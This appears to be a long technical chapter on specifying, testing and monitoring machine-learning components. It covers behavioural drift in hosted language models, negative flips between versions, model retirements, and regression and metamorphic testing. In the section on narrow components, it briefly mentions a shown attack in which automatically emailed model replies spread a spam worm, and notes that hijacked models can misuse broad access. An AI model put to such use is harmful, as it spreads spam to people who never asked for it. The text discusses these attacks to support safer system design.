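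Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave three language models the text of the Spec and asked them to judge what complied with it. The judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42), which could result from ambiguous wording or from poor judging. In some cases the researchers traced the disagreement to principles in the Spec that contradicted each other or allowed more than one reading.

The 70,000 cases do not show how often ordinary users encounter a gap, because the researchers wrote every request to force a conflict. The method also misses gaps that all the models fill the same way. If all twelve answered "4 grams" to the question about Mrs Hale, the method would record perfect agreement. Richter and Papadakis found the same weakness in tools that detect disagreement between programs. The models and the Spec date from 2025, so the figures do not apply to the October 2026 text.

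OpenAI has also released prompts that it uses to test whether models follow the Spec. A developer can run them on the model behind an application. But they cover only OpenAI's requirements, so the hospital would still need its own questions about light patients and warfarin.

### The case for narrow components

If nobody can write down what a general-purpose model should do in every setting, developers could use components that do less, an approach El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for. They call a system general when outside users can ask it to perform many different tasks, regardless of its size. By this definition, a model with trillions of parameters that only recommends videos is specialised.

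They argue mainly that engineers can build and check a well-specified module separately, like the parts of the tax calculator. They cite SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does nothing else, researchers have been able to study it closely for decades, and nearly all complex modern software now depends on it. A narrow job also makes it clear which privileges a module needs. A model that only answers questions doesn't need access to the internet or the file system, and it can do less damage without that access if it is hijacked. The model's output can still be dangerous. Researchers have shown that when a program automatically emails a language model's replies, an attacker can use it to spread a spam worm.

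They add that general models need training data from many sources, which makes harmful or private material harder to find and remove. Longer inputs also give attackers more opportunities to manipulate a model.

Statistics supplies an argument on the other side, known as Stein's paradox. Suppose someone measures k separate quantities, with k at least 3, and each measurement xᵢ has an independent, normally distributed error with variance σ². The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. But the estimates

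(1 − (k − 2)σ² / Σxⱼ²) · xᵢ

which use all the measurements at once, have a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. By analogy, a model that learns from many tasks should beat a set of models that each learn from one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer that pooling can cost far more computation, and that one poisoned source can then affect everything. Another answer is that the guarantee covers only the total. The estimate of any single quantity can get worse, which is little comfort to a hospital that needs only that one.

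Some producers are sympathetic to specialisation. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favours advanced systems that are problem-oriented and "tend towards the domain specific".

But a narrow component can still be poorly specified. El-Mhamdi and colleagues list translation, email drafting and content recommendation among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify. The shopping site's classifier only labeled text positive or negative, and it still lost the broadband customer's message. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn of "hypertelia", a term from biology for an organ that has grown beyond its usefulness, such as a deer's oversized antlers. A tool adapted too closely to one setting may stop working outside it. This is a particular danger in reuse, because a downstream developer is taking the tool to a new setting.

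When a task is hard to specify, they fall back on specifying who decides. They cite WeBuildAI, a system that helps a charity choose who receives donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity's staff have some say in its decisions, and each can either write a model of their own preferences or have the software learn one. The authority levels in the companies' documents partly specify who decides, because they give the hospital the right to set its own policy on doses. The hospital then has to use that right, for instance by having its drugs committee set the limit for patients under 50 kilograms.

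### Rules or judgement on the ward

Anthropic replies that rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee. It concedes that rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, but argues that a model which understands a rule's purpose can generalise to cases the rule doesn't mention. This is plausible, and hospitals treat experienced nurses the same way, but the announcement gives it as a reason for Anthropic's approach, not as an experimental result. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, models handled unstated conditional requirements worst, and a lower limit for light patients is a requirement of that kind.

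Suppose the hospital builds a separate dose calculator. It takes a drug, an age and a weight, and returns the maximum dose from the committee's table. If a field is empty, it returns an error. The hospital could use this calculator or let the general model answer alone.

| Nurse's question | Dose calculator | General model using judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for an adult who weighs 42 kg | Returns the committee's figure every time | May apply a lower limit, but not necessarily the committee's |
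| Maximum for an adult, weight not given | Returns an error | May ask, warn or assume a typical weight |
| Maximum for a patient already taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol | Has no field for this, so returns a figure that is too high | May notice and subtract the earlier dose |
| "What would thirty of these do?" | Cannot answer | May help a nurse, or may misjudge who is asking |

The calculator is better in the first two rows because somebody foresaw those questions. In the third row it is dangerous because its answer looks as reliable as the others. The committee could add a field for other medicines, but only after someone had thought of cold remedies. The general model might catch that problem unprompted, but the hospital can't know how often it will.

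The hospital could use both. The general model could read the question, ask for missing details, look for complications such as the cold remedy, and pass the drug, age and weight to the calculator. Only the calculator would supply the maximum dose. If the model misreads 42 kilograms as 72, the calculator will return the wrong maximum. But there is a right answer for what weight a sentence states, so the hospital can measure how often the model gets it wrong on a few hundred real questions before any nurse relies on it.

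## Behaviour that changes while the interface stays the same

The hospital's results on a few hundred test questions apply only to the model it tested. Suppose that model runs on its producer's computers. The hospital's program sends each nurse's question to a fixed web address and gets back a drug, an age and a weight, which the dose calculator reads as kilograms. One nurse gives a patient's weight as "93 lb". The model converts this to 42 kilograms, although nobody specified that it should, and the calculator applies the lower limit for light patients. A month later, the producer replaces the model with a newer one that misreads fewer questions overall but, given the same question, returns 93. The calculator reads this as 93 kilograms and returns the limit for a much heavier patient.

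Behavioural drift is a change in what a component returns while its name and interface stay the same. The interface, or API, is here the address, the format of the question and the three fields of the reply. A program can easily check that the weight field contains a number, and 93 passes that check. The "93 lb" question is also a negative flip, an input that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version gets wrong.

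Developers who use an ordinary software library normally decide when to install a new version, and can keep the old one if the new one breaks something. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that hosted language models are different, because a provider can change the weights, safety policies or serving equipment while the address stays the same.

The hospital had also come to rely on behaviour that nobody had promised. The model answered the hospital's test questions in pounds correctly, so the developer saw no need to mention units in the prompt. Software engineers call this pattern Hyrum's law: once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour they can observe, whether or not it is guaranteed. Learned components are especially prone to this because their documentation specifies so little. In the prompt experiments by Yang and colleagues,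 large regressions between model versions were almost twice as common for requirements left out of the prompt.

### Tennis becomes sports

Some of the early evidence comes from commercial image-labelling services, which take a photograph and return labels with confidence scores. In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) repeatedly sent the same photographs to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services over 11 months in 2018 and 2019. Top labels were generally stable, but in one service they changed for 16.2 percent of a set of 1,650 photographs and 5.9 percent of a set of 5,000. Where the top label stayed the same, its confidence hardly moved. Two of the services also changed the capitalisation of their labels during the study, which matters because a program that compares labels letter by letter treats "Dog" and "dog" as different.

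A follow-up by Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues (2020), *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!*, gives examples from one service. Between November 2018 and March 2019, the service's top label for one photograph changed from "tennis" to "sports", and for another from "skiing" to "snow". All four labels may well be correct, so an accuracy test could miss these changes.

The paper illustrates the danger with an invented developer, Pam, who builds a fall detector for a care home. Her program looks for a "person" whose outline changes quickly from vertical to horizontal, and staff check the uncertain cases by hand. Three months later, the service starts labelling some people "child", and the staff have more cases to check than they can manage. Pam cannot go back to the old model because the service offers no way to request a particular version. The 2019 paper had recommended that developers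 be able to request the model as it stood on a given date.

### What one point of accuracy can hide

For *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) collected 1.76 million predictions from commercial speech, text and image services between 2020 and 2022. Performance shifted in more than 60 percent of the 63 combinations of service and dataset they tested. On one set of film reviews, about 10 percent of the predictions from Amazon's sentiment service changed, but its accuracy moved by only about 1 percent.

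These figures are compatible because an update can fix some errors while introducing others. With two possible labels, every changed prediction does one or the other. Let P be the share of inputs that go from wrong to right, and N the share that go from right to wrong. Then:

P + N = share of predictions that changed

P − N = change in accuracy

If 10 percent of predictions change and accuracy rises by one percentage point, P is 5.5 percent and N is 4.5 percent. Suppose an update like this happens to the shopping site's classifier, which is right on 920 of 1,000 reviews:

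| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 875 | 45 | 920 |
| Old version wrong | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy on the site rises from 92 to 93 percent. But 45 of the new version's 70 errors are on reviews that the old version got right, so a developer who had worked around the old errors would be unprepared for those 45.

Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, divide the number of negative flips by the total number of inputs, which gives 4.5 percent here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of inputs that the old version got right, which gives 4.9 percent. The two rates differ more when the old version was less accurate. If it got 10 percent of inputs right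 and the new version gets half of those wrong, the first rate is 5 percent and the second is 50 percent.

When a task has more than two labels, a prediction can also change from one wrong answer to another. Echterhoff and colleagues count these changes separately, because users may have learned to cope with a familiar mistake.

Confidence scores can also drift. Between 2020 and 2021, the accuracy of Microsoft's speech service on a set of spoken digits fell by 1.5 percent, but its confidence scores rose by 31.7 percentage points on the recordings it labelled the same way in both years. A program that sent any result below 90 percent confidence to a person for checking would probably have sent fewer, even though the results were no more accurate.

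Negative flips are harder to measure in language models because the same model can give different answers to the same question. If it is right with probability p, two answers from an unchanged model will show an apparent negative flip, with the first right and the second wrong, with probability p(1 − p). For p = 0.8, that is 16 percent. Xu and Wu (2026) dealt with this in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* by asking each model 900 questions, 50 times each. They studied three upgrades in the sequence from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, on three benchmarks. Some upgrades raised the overall score by as much as 7.3 points, but up to 8.3 percent of questions got reliably worse answers, which the score did not reveal. Where the overall score fell, up to 10.7 percent got reliably better ones.

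### Did GPT-4 get worse at writing code?

In the best-known report of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each version 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that tests programs automatically, and submitted the replies unedited. The site accepted 52 percent of the replies from the March version of GPT-4 but only 10 percent of those from the June version.

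Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the experiment, as first published, did not test whether the code was correct. The June version had started putting three backticks and the word "python" before its code, and three more backticks after it. A chat window uses these marks to format the code, but they are not valid Python, so LeetCode rejected the whole reply. To test whether the code itself was correct, the researchers removed everything else and submitted it again, and they included the results in the final version of the paper reporting the experiment.

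| Version | Accepted as returned | Accepted after removing other text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The objection is therefore correct about the code. The added text caused the entire fall, and GPT-4's programs may have improved, although a gain of nine problems out of 50 could be partly luck.

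The effect on a downstream developer depends on how their program handles the reply. A program that already stripped the marks would have gone from 52 to 70 percent with the new version, while one that ran each reply unaltered would have fallen from 52 to 10 percent.

Most people would accept a program in a code block, with no explanation around it, as "the code only", which is what the prompt asked for, although on a strict reading the June version disobeyed the prompt. LeetCode needed the entire reply to be valid Python, but nobody had written that down. The March version of GPT-4 met this requirement by default, so a developer who tested only that version had no sign that it needed stating.

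Drift can also improve a failing system. The researchers tested an agent from LangChain, a popular framework for building on language models, that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent could parse replies only in a set format and returned an error otherwise. In one case, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer but put it in the wrong format. The agent's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2 percent with the March version to 37.8 percent with the June version.

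On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points and 12.2 percent of its answers changed, so between 4.2 and 8.2 percent of its answers must have gone from right to wrong. Some of these changes could be ordinary randomness. The researchers measured randomness on an opinion survey by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. The two runs differed on 2.8 percent of answers for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version, compared with 27 percent between the versions.

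The dispute also covered GPT-4's ability to identify prime numbers. The first test used only primes, and accuracy fell sharply between the March and June versions. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that both versions were guessing, with the March version nearly always answering "prime" and the June version nearly always answering "composite". The final paper tested equal numbers of primes and composites and still found that accuracy fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with a factor below 30, whereas the final paper drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than four-fifths of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently find these easy factors. The June version had stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt asked for them, and its replies averaged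 four characters, compared with 638 for the March version.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour, and see no evidence that GPT-4 lost any capability. They accept that this distinction is of little help to developers, whose programs can break even if only the behaviour changes. Zou, one of the paper's authors, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

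The fall to 10 percent came with a version change, although Chishti and colleagues cite it as drift "without any version change". OpenAI offered the March and June models side by side as dated snapshots, so developers could still request the March one. The risk falls on developers who use an undated name, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an example. Researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

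### Thai characters in English answers

A dated name identifies a set of weights, but the provider's servers and software also affect the output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse for some users that summer:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. After a routine change to how the company spread traffic among its servers, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour of 31 August.
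- On 25 August, a faulty setting on one type of server began to give high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The faulty step sometimes dropped the most probable word altogether. An earlier workaround had been hiding the fault, and Anthropic had removed it in the belief that it was no longer needed.

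About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so these users' later messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. A customer's own tests might also have missed it. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted independently, a daily test of 100 requests has a 45 percent chance of including no misrouted requests. If sticky routing sends all 100 to the same server, that chance rises to about 99 percent.

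Customers also find it hard to tell such faults from chance. When Chishti and colleagues tested Claude through its website, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect an unannounced infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so randomness is just as plausible.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described drift caused by three changes in Claude Code rather than by the weights or servers. The company first lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug then made the program discard Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Finally, a new line in the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that line, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3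 percent drop. Developers who called the same models directly through the API were unaffected.

Both accounts come from the company responsible, so outsiders can't fully check them. But no outsider could have traced the faults to a compiler or a routing rule.

### When a producer withdraws a model

A hosted model can also become unavailable. The producer's promise about how long the model will be available is separate from any promise about how it will behave, since the model may answer exactly as before until it stops. But the customer then has to adopt a replacement, which may behave differently.

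In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched code published on GitHub for commits, or recorded code changes, that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects and matched 5,139 of the commits to an official retirement. Of the matched commits, 3,933 involved a model that had shut down by the time of the study, and developers made 72 percent of these after the shutdown date. Two people read a sample of 300 matched commits and found that many were not real migrations, especially among those dated before a shutdown. Adjusting for this raised the estimated share made after shutdown to 82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 79 to 84.

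The readers classed only 40 percent of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product. Another 45 percent looked like planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14 percent tidied up lists of models. These labels don't support Kim's abstract, which equates late migrations with applications that had already started failing. By the same labels, about a third of all migrations were identifiable repairs after a shutdown. The true share could be higher, because programmers don't always describe what went wrong.

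Longer notice seems to help, though less consistently than the averages suggest:

| Retired model or service | Notice in days | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by a little over 60 percent. But the notice period varies only between retirements, and the analysis covers just 13 of them. Across those 13, longer notice correlated moderately with fewer late changes (−0.53, p = 0.06). The Assistants API is also unusual because leaving it requires rewriting code, not just changing a name, which may make developers plan ahead. The other five rows show no clear trend.

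In 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8 percent), the failure was hard to see because the program had been catching the error and carrying on. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Changing the model's name was not always enough, because some replacements reject settings that the old model accepted, such as the limit on reply length. About 7.5 percent of commits mention changes to such settings.

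Only 4.5 percent of the commit messages mention an evaluation or regression suite, tests that could show whether the replacement works as well. Some developers may have run tests without mentioning them, and 11 percent of the changes added a line of code that checks or evaluates something. Even so, most developers seem to have changed the name without testing the replacement.

The sample contains only public code changes whose messages name the retired model. It misses projects that switched without saying so and projects whose owners abandoned them when the model stopped. GitHub limits search results and Kim kept at most 300 from each search period, so busy months are incomplete. The 82 percent applies to these public projects, and the figure for companies' private software could be quite different.

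### Keeping the old behaviour

A developer can pin a version by requesting a dated model instead of an undated name. This is usually the easiest protection against a deliberate update, and it would have kept the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in place. It does not prevent faults in the provider's servers, and it ends when the provider retires the model. In Kim's sample, a pinned version was the immediate cause of trouble in 6 of 118 genuine migrations. The broadband company downloaded the shopping site's classifier, so it can keep its copy for as long as it likes, but it would then miss any improvements the site makes.

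Notice periods give developers time to prepare. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Neither promise covers how the successor will behave. A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it, and an email may go to a contractor who opened the account and has since left. Kim suggests putting warnings in the API's replies, where the running program can record them.

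Producers can also train a new model to match the old one where the old one was right. MUSCLE, a method from Echterhoff and colleagues, is for developers who specialise a general language model with an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. When the general model changes, the developer has to train a new adapter. Echterhoff and colleagues tested the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on a benchmark where the model picks the most likely ending to a passage. Accuracy rose only from 72.7 to 72.9 percent, but 10.3 percent of all questions went from right to wrong.

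MUSCLE gives the new adapter a second round of training on the task's examples. Training pulls the adapter towards the new model's probabilities where it predicts the next piece of text correctly, and towards the old model's where it doesn't. In the Llama test, this cut the negative flip rate by about 40 percent, to 6.1 percent, and raised accuracy to 79.5 percent. Some of the reduction probably comes from the higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. But total errors fell by only 24 percent, so the method seems to have reduced negative flips in particular.

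MUSCLE worked much less well when the new model was far better than the old one. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, two small Microsoft models, it reduced negative flips on multiple-choice tasks by 5 percent or less. On school mathematics, where Phi 1 solved only 3.4 percent of problems, it lowered the new model's accuracy by three points. It also needs both models' probabilities, so customers of a hosted model generally can't use it themselves.

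Other researchers build the limit into the training goal. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes minimising the new model's errors while keeping its negative flip rate within a chosen cap, which may be zero. In practice, training only approximates this condition, by penalising disagreement with the old model. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with classifiers that gain new categories. Its method is designed to preserve the gap between the correct old category's score and that of its nearest rival, so that a small shift does not change the answer. This can make the classifier worse at learning the new categories.

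Sheng and Lu leave the new model unchanged and send inputs at risk of a negative flip back to the old one. They tested ways to predict these flips in six updates of small open-weight models. The new model's confidence best predicted them on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while comparing the two models' probabilities more often helped with harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every update. Their fallback is only a proof of concept and requires running both models, so it stops working with a hosted model once the provider shuts down the old version.

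## Tests for behaviour that average accuracy leaves open

Before the broadband company adopts a new version of the shopping site's classifier, it needs to know how that version handles polite fault reports. The classifier's accuracy on product reviews doesn't measure this, so the company has to write its own test. It first states the requirement that any message reporting a missing, broken or late item goes to the complaints desk, however politely the customer words it. It then picks inputs, such as 200 fault reports from last year's mail, decides what counts as a pass, and sets an acceptable failure rate. Anyone can then check whether the classifier meets the requirement, which they couldn't do when it was only something the complaints manager expected.

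D'Amour and colleagues treat stress tests in this way, as attempts to falsify an explicit statement about how a model will behave.

Some expectations are too vague to test directly. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives the example of a chatbot that should answer "accurately" from a company's documents. This could mean that the documents support every claim, that dates and numbers match those in the documents, and that the chatbot declines to answer when the documents are insufficient. A program can compare the dates, but whoever writes the test has to decide what "insufficient" means.

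### Subgroups, new conditions and matched pairs

A **stratified** test divides a test set by some feature of the inputs and measures the accuracy in each group, or the gap between the best and worst groups. If 5 percent of the company's messages are polite fault reports, and the classifier gets only 40 percent of those right but 94.7 percent of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 92 percent. Scores for small groups are noisy. A test set of 1,000 messages would contain about 50 polite fault reports, and the standard error of their 40 percent score would be about 7 percentage points.

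A **shifted** test measures average performance on inputs that differ from the training data in a specific way. The tester can alter existing inputs, for example by adding noise to photographs, or collect new ones under different conditions, as with the unfamiliar retinal camera in the seed experiments. The broadband company might run the classifier on transcripts of phone calls and compare its accuracy with that on ordinary messages.

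A **contrastive** test changes one feature of an input and compares the outputs. The company could delete "please" from each of its 200 fault reports and measure the share of labels that change. If 30 change, the metric is 15 percent. Accuracy could stay the same despite these changes, because labels that become correct can offset labels that become wrong. The company doesn't need to know the correct labels for this test, but it must be sure that the edit shouldn't affect them, as deleting "not" might.

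### CheckList and the sentence about the plane

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) organised such tests into a method called CheckList. The tester draws a table whose rows are capabilities a language task may require, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, and a directional test changes it in a way that should move the output in a particular direction, if at all. Templates such as "I didn't love the {food, flight, service}" generate many examples for each cell.

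They tried the method on commercial sentiment services and on BERT, which they had fine-tuned on film reviews. The services have changed since, but the failure rates illustrate what the method can find:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one place name with another changes the result | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| Adding a phrase such as "You are lame." makes the score more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
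| "The food is not poor." comes out negative | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." comes out negative | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% |

The last two rows each cover many sentences of the same form. BERT had correctly classified 91.5 percent of the held-out review sentences containing negation, so it would have scored well on a stratified test of negation. The reviews evidently contained too few sentences like the one about the plane, or other words in them indicated the correct label.

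The team behind Microsoft's service had already tested it extensively. In a five-hour session with the researchers, the team thought of about 30 tests, implemented about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those who received a short list of capabilities to test wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 such bugs, and those who also had templates wrote 13.5 and found 6.2. Most of the increase in bugs found therefore came from the list. The groups had only six people each, and participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, though another person's ratings gave nearly identical totals.

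### Capabilities as soft specifications

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, propose treating each capability as a "soft" specification and using a model's failure rate to measure how well it meets that specification. To get test inputs for a capability, a developer can select existing data, alter it, fill in templates or collect new examples. Selecting existing data takes little effort but can be crude. When the researchers searched product reviews for "not" or "n't" to test negation, the search matched 51.6 percent of the reviews.

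They also trained 100 sentiment models that differed only in their random seed and had similar accuracy on the original kind of review. Scores on capability tests helped, to varying degrees, to predict which models would do well on other kinds of review.

Developers and producers can also use capabilities to discuss failures without sharing data. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a government engineer can't show an outside contractor the classified satellite images on which the contractor's model fails. The engineer can instead describe the missing capability and build a test for it from public images. The broadband company could do the same instead of sharing its customers' private messages.

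### Testing without an answer key

Later researchers have applied invariance tests to large language models on a much larger scale. Software engineers call the general method metamorphic testing. Instead of a correct answer for each input, the tester specifies a relation between inputs and a relation that should then hold between outputs:

if R_in(x₁, x₂), then R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If one input is a paraphrase of another, the model should give both the same label. If the labels differ, at least one is wrong, so a tester can detect the error without knowing which label is wrong.

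Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier papers and implemented 36. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, and an average of 18 percent failed. The method caught some failures that tests with labelled answers missed. But when the researchers checked 937 of the apparent failures by hand, only about 60 percent were genuine. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their tool, the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 percent depending on the relation and the task. A developer can therefore greatly reduce false alarms by choosing relations that suit the task.

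*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates tests from a developer's own prompt. It uses a language model to extract rules about the prompt's inputs and outputs, then writes tests for those rules. One prompt asked for the part of speech of a word in a given sentence. The extracted rules required a single word, but the prompt did not specify whether "ice cream" was allowed. A developer who reads the rules can notice that gap before running any tests. Some models also treated the prompt's instruction "Return only the part of speech tag" as allowing an explanation after the tag.

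Across 22 prompts and four models, PromptPex's tests produced more rule-breaking outputs than tests from another generator based on a language model. However, PromptPex takes its rules from the prompt, so they would probably not include the travel adviser's need to mention visas. The developer would have to think of that rule and add it by hand.

### Regression suites for hosted models

A regression test checks that something that used to work still does. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, examined how to adapt such tests to hosted language models. They had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family detect toxic comments, using four prompts and two datasets, and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8 percent of the 80 resulting combinations. Across all updates, 10.9 percent of individual predictions went from right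 to wrong.

One update lowered the accuracy of toxicity detection on discussions from GitHub, a site for programmers, by an average of 16.8 percent, but raised it by 11.8 percent on general web comments. The producer could truthfully have announced better detection, but a developer who moderates programmers' discussions would have been worse off.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a regression test should fail when the score for a slice, a group of related inputs, falls below a threshold. Single predictions change too often to be useful for this, and overall accuracy doesn't show what went wrong. Toxic discussions made up 42.5 percent of the GitHub data but 90 percent of the regressions. They also recommend recording the prompt's version along with the model's, because the best prompt for one model was often not the best for the next. Testing only inputs on which a model's answers vary between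 runs would not be enough, because in 63.8 percent of the regressions the model had given the same answer in all 20 runs.

A change to the prompt can do similar damage. Commey wrote three suites of 30 tests each, for extracting data, answering from sources with citations, and following instructions. When generic rules were added to the prompts of a small model, Qwen 2.5, its passes changed as follows:

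| Suite | Original prompt | With generic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Answering from sources | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Following instructions | 20 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Total | 50 of 90 | 48 of 90 |

A developer who looked only at the total would see almost no change. (The tests for answering from sources looked for citation marks and expected words, so they don't establish whether the answers were true.)

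Choosing useful slices by hand is laborious. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates it for agents that repair software. Its program groups tests in which the agent behaved similarly and had the same result. On average, more than 97 percent of the tests in a slice had the same outcome, compared with 74 to 84 percent for standard clustering methods. Some of this agreement is built in, because the program uses those outcomes to form the slices. After a change, the developer runs a few tests from each slice, and the program ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. Checking slices in this order found the affected ones sooner than checking them in random order, which is a weak baseline.

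### Gates that block an update

Chishti and colleagues propose using such tests to decide whether an update may go ahead. The developer writes "production contracts", rules for what the model must do in the application, with a threshold for each, and groups the tests by risk so that good results in one group can't hide failures in another. A gate then compares each group's results with its threshold and blocks the update until someone has reviewed any violation. For an assistant that writes server code, Chishti and colleagues suggest a pass rate above 95 percent on database functions, perfect compliance with a data format, and no security violations. A similar proposal, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), recommends rerunning a fixed test suite whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying document collection changes.

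A gate works only if the developer can keep the old version running while testing the new one. When a producer changes a hosted model without notice, the same tests can detect the change but can't block it.

Chishti and colleagues tested their proposal by hand. They wrote 25 prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times on seven Claude models. The results were fairly stable for database and authentication functions but varied more for tasks involving structured data. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when it should have written Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in data nobody had requested.

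The trial shows that a small suite can expose incompatibilities between models. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers chose prompts to target failures they anticipated. They also set the thresholds by intuition. They did not test an automatic gate in a working product, so the trial doesn't show how many bad updates a gate would stop or how many good ones it would delay.

### Fifty-nine passes

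Three to five runs are also far too few to establish that a model is reliable. The formula for finding an unstated requirement by reading outputs also gives the number of passes a developer needs. A component that handles 95 percent of randomly chosen inputs correctly will pass n tests in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. To support a pass rate above 95 percent with 95 percent confidence, that probability must be at most 5 percent:

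0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

The developer therefore needs 59 passes without a failure. If one test fails, it takes 93 tests to support the same claim. The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of tests:

| Tests passed without a failure | Pass rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 36.8% |
| 5 | above 54.9% |
| 25 | above 88.7% |
| 59 | above 95.0% |
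| 299 | above 99.0% |
| 2,995 | above 99.9% |

A model that fails a prompt one time in five will pass five runs in a row 33 percent of the time. No number of passes can prove that security violations never happen, so a rule of "no violations" can only mean that none occurred in the tests.

The calculation applies only to inputs like those sampled. If the company draws 59 fault reports at random from its mail and the classifier handles them all correctly, this supports a claim about fault reports in that mail, but not about phone transcripts, or about next year's mail if customers start writing differently. Repeated runs can't replace different inputs. Running 12 prompts five times each gives 60 results, but they are little evidence of how the model would handle a thirteenth prompt. For the same reason, 200 sentences from one CheckList template are weaker evidence than 200 separate messages.

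A gate also needs enough tests to avoid blocking good updates. A gate that requires 59 passes out of 59 tests will block a model with a true pass rate of 99 percent about 45 percent of the time. Allowing up to four failures in 181 tests gives the same assurance that the pass rate is above 95 percent, but blocks the same model only about 4 percent of the time.

Comparing two versions takes even more tests. Commey estimates that an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points requires 400 to 600 tests per version. That is about right for pass rates above 90 percent, but by the standard formula, detecting a fall from 75 to 70 percent takes about 1,250 per version. Developers can often use fewer tests by running both versions on the same inputs.

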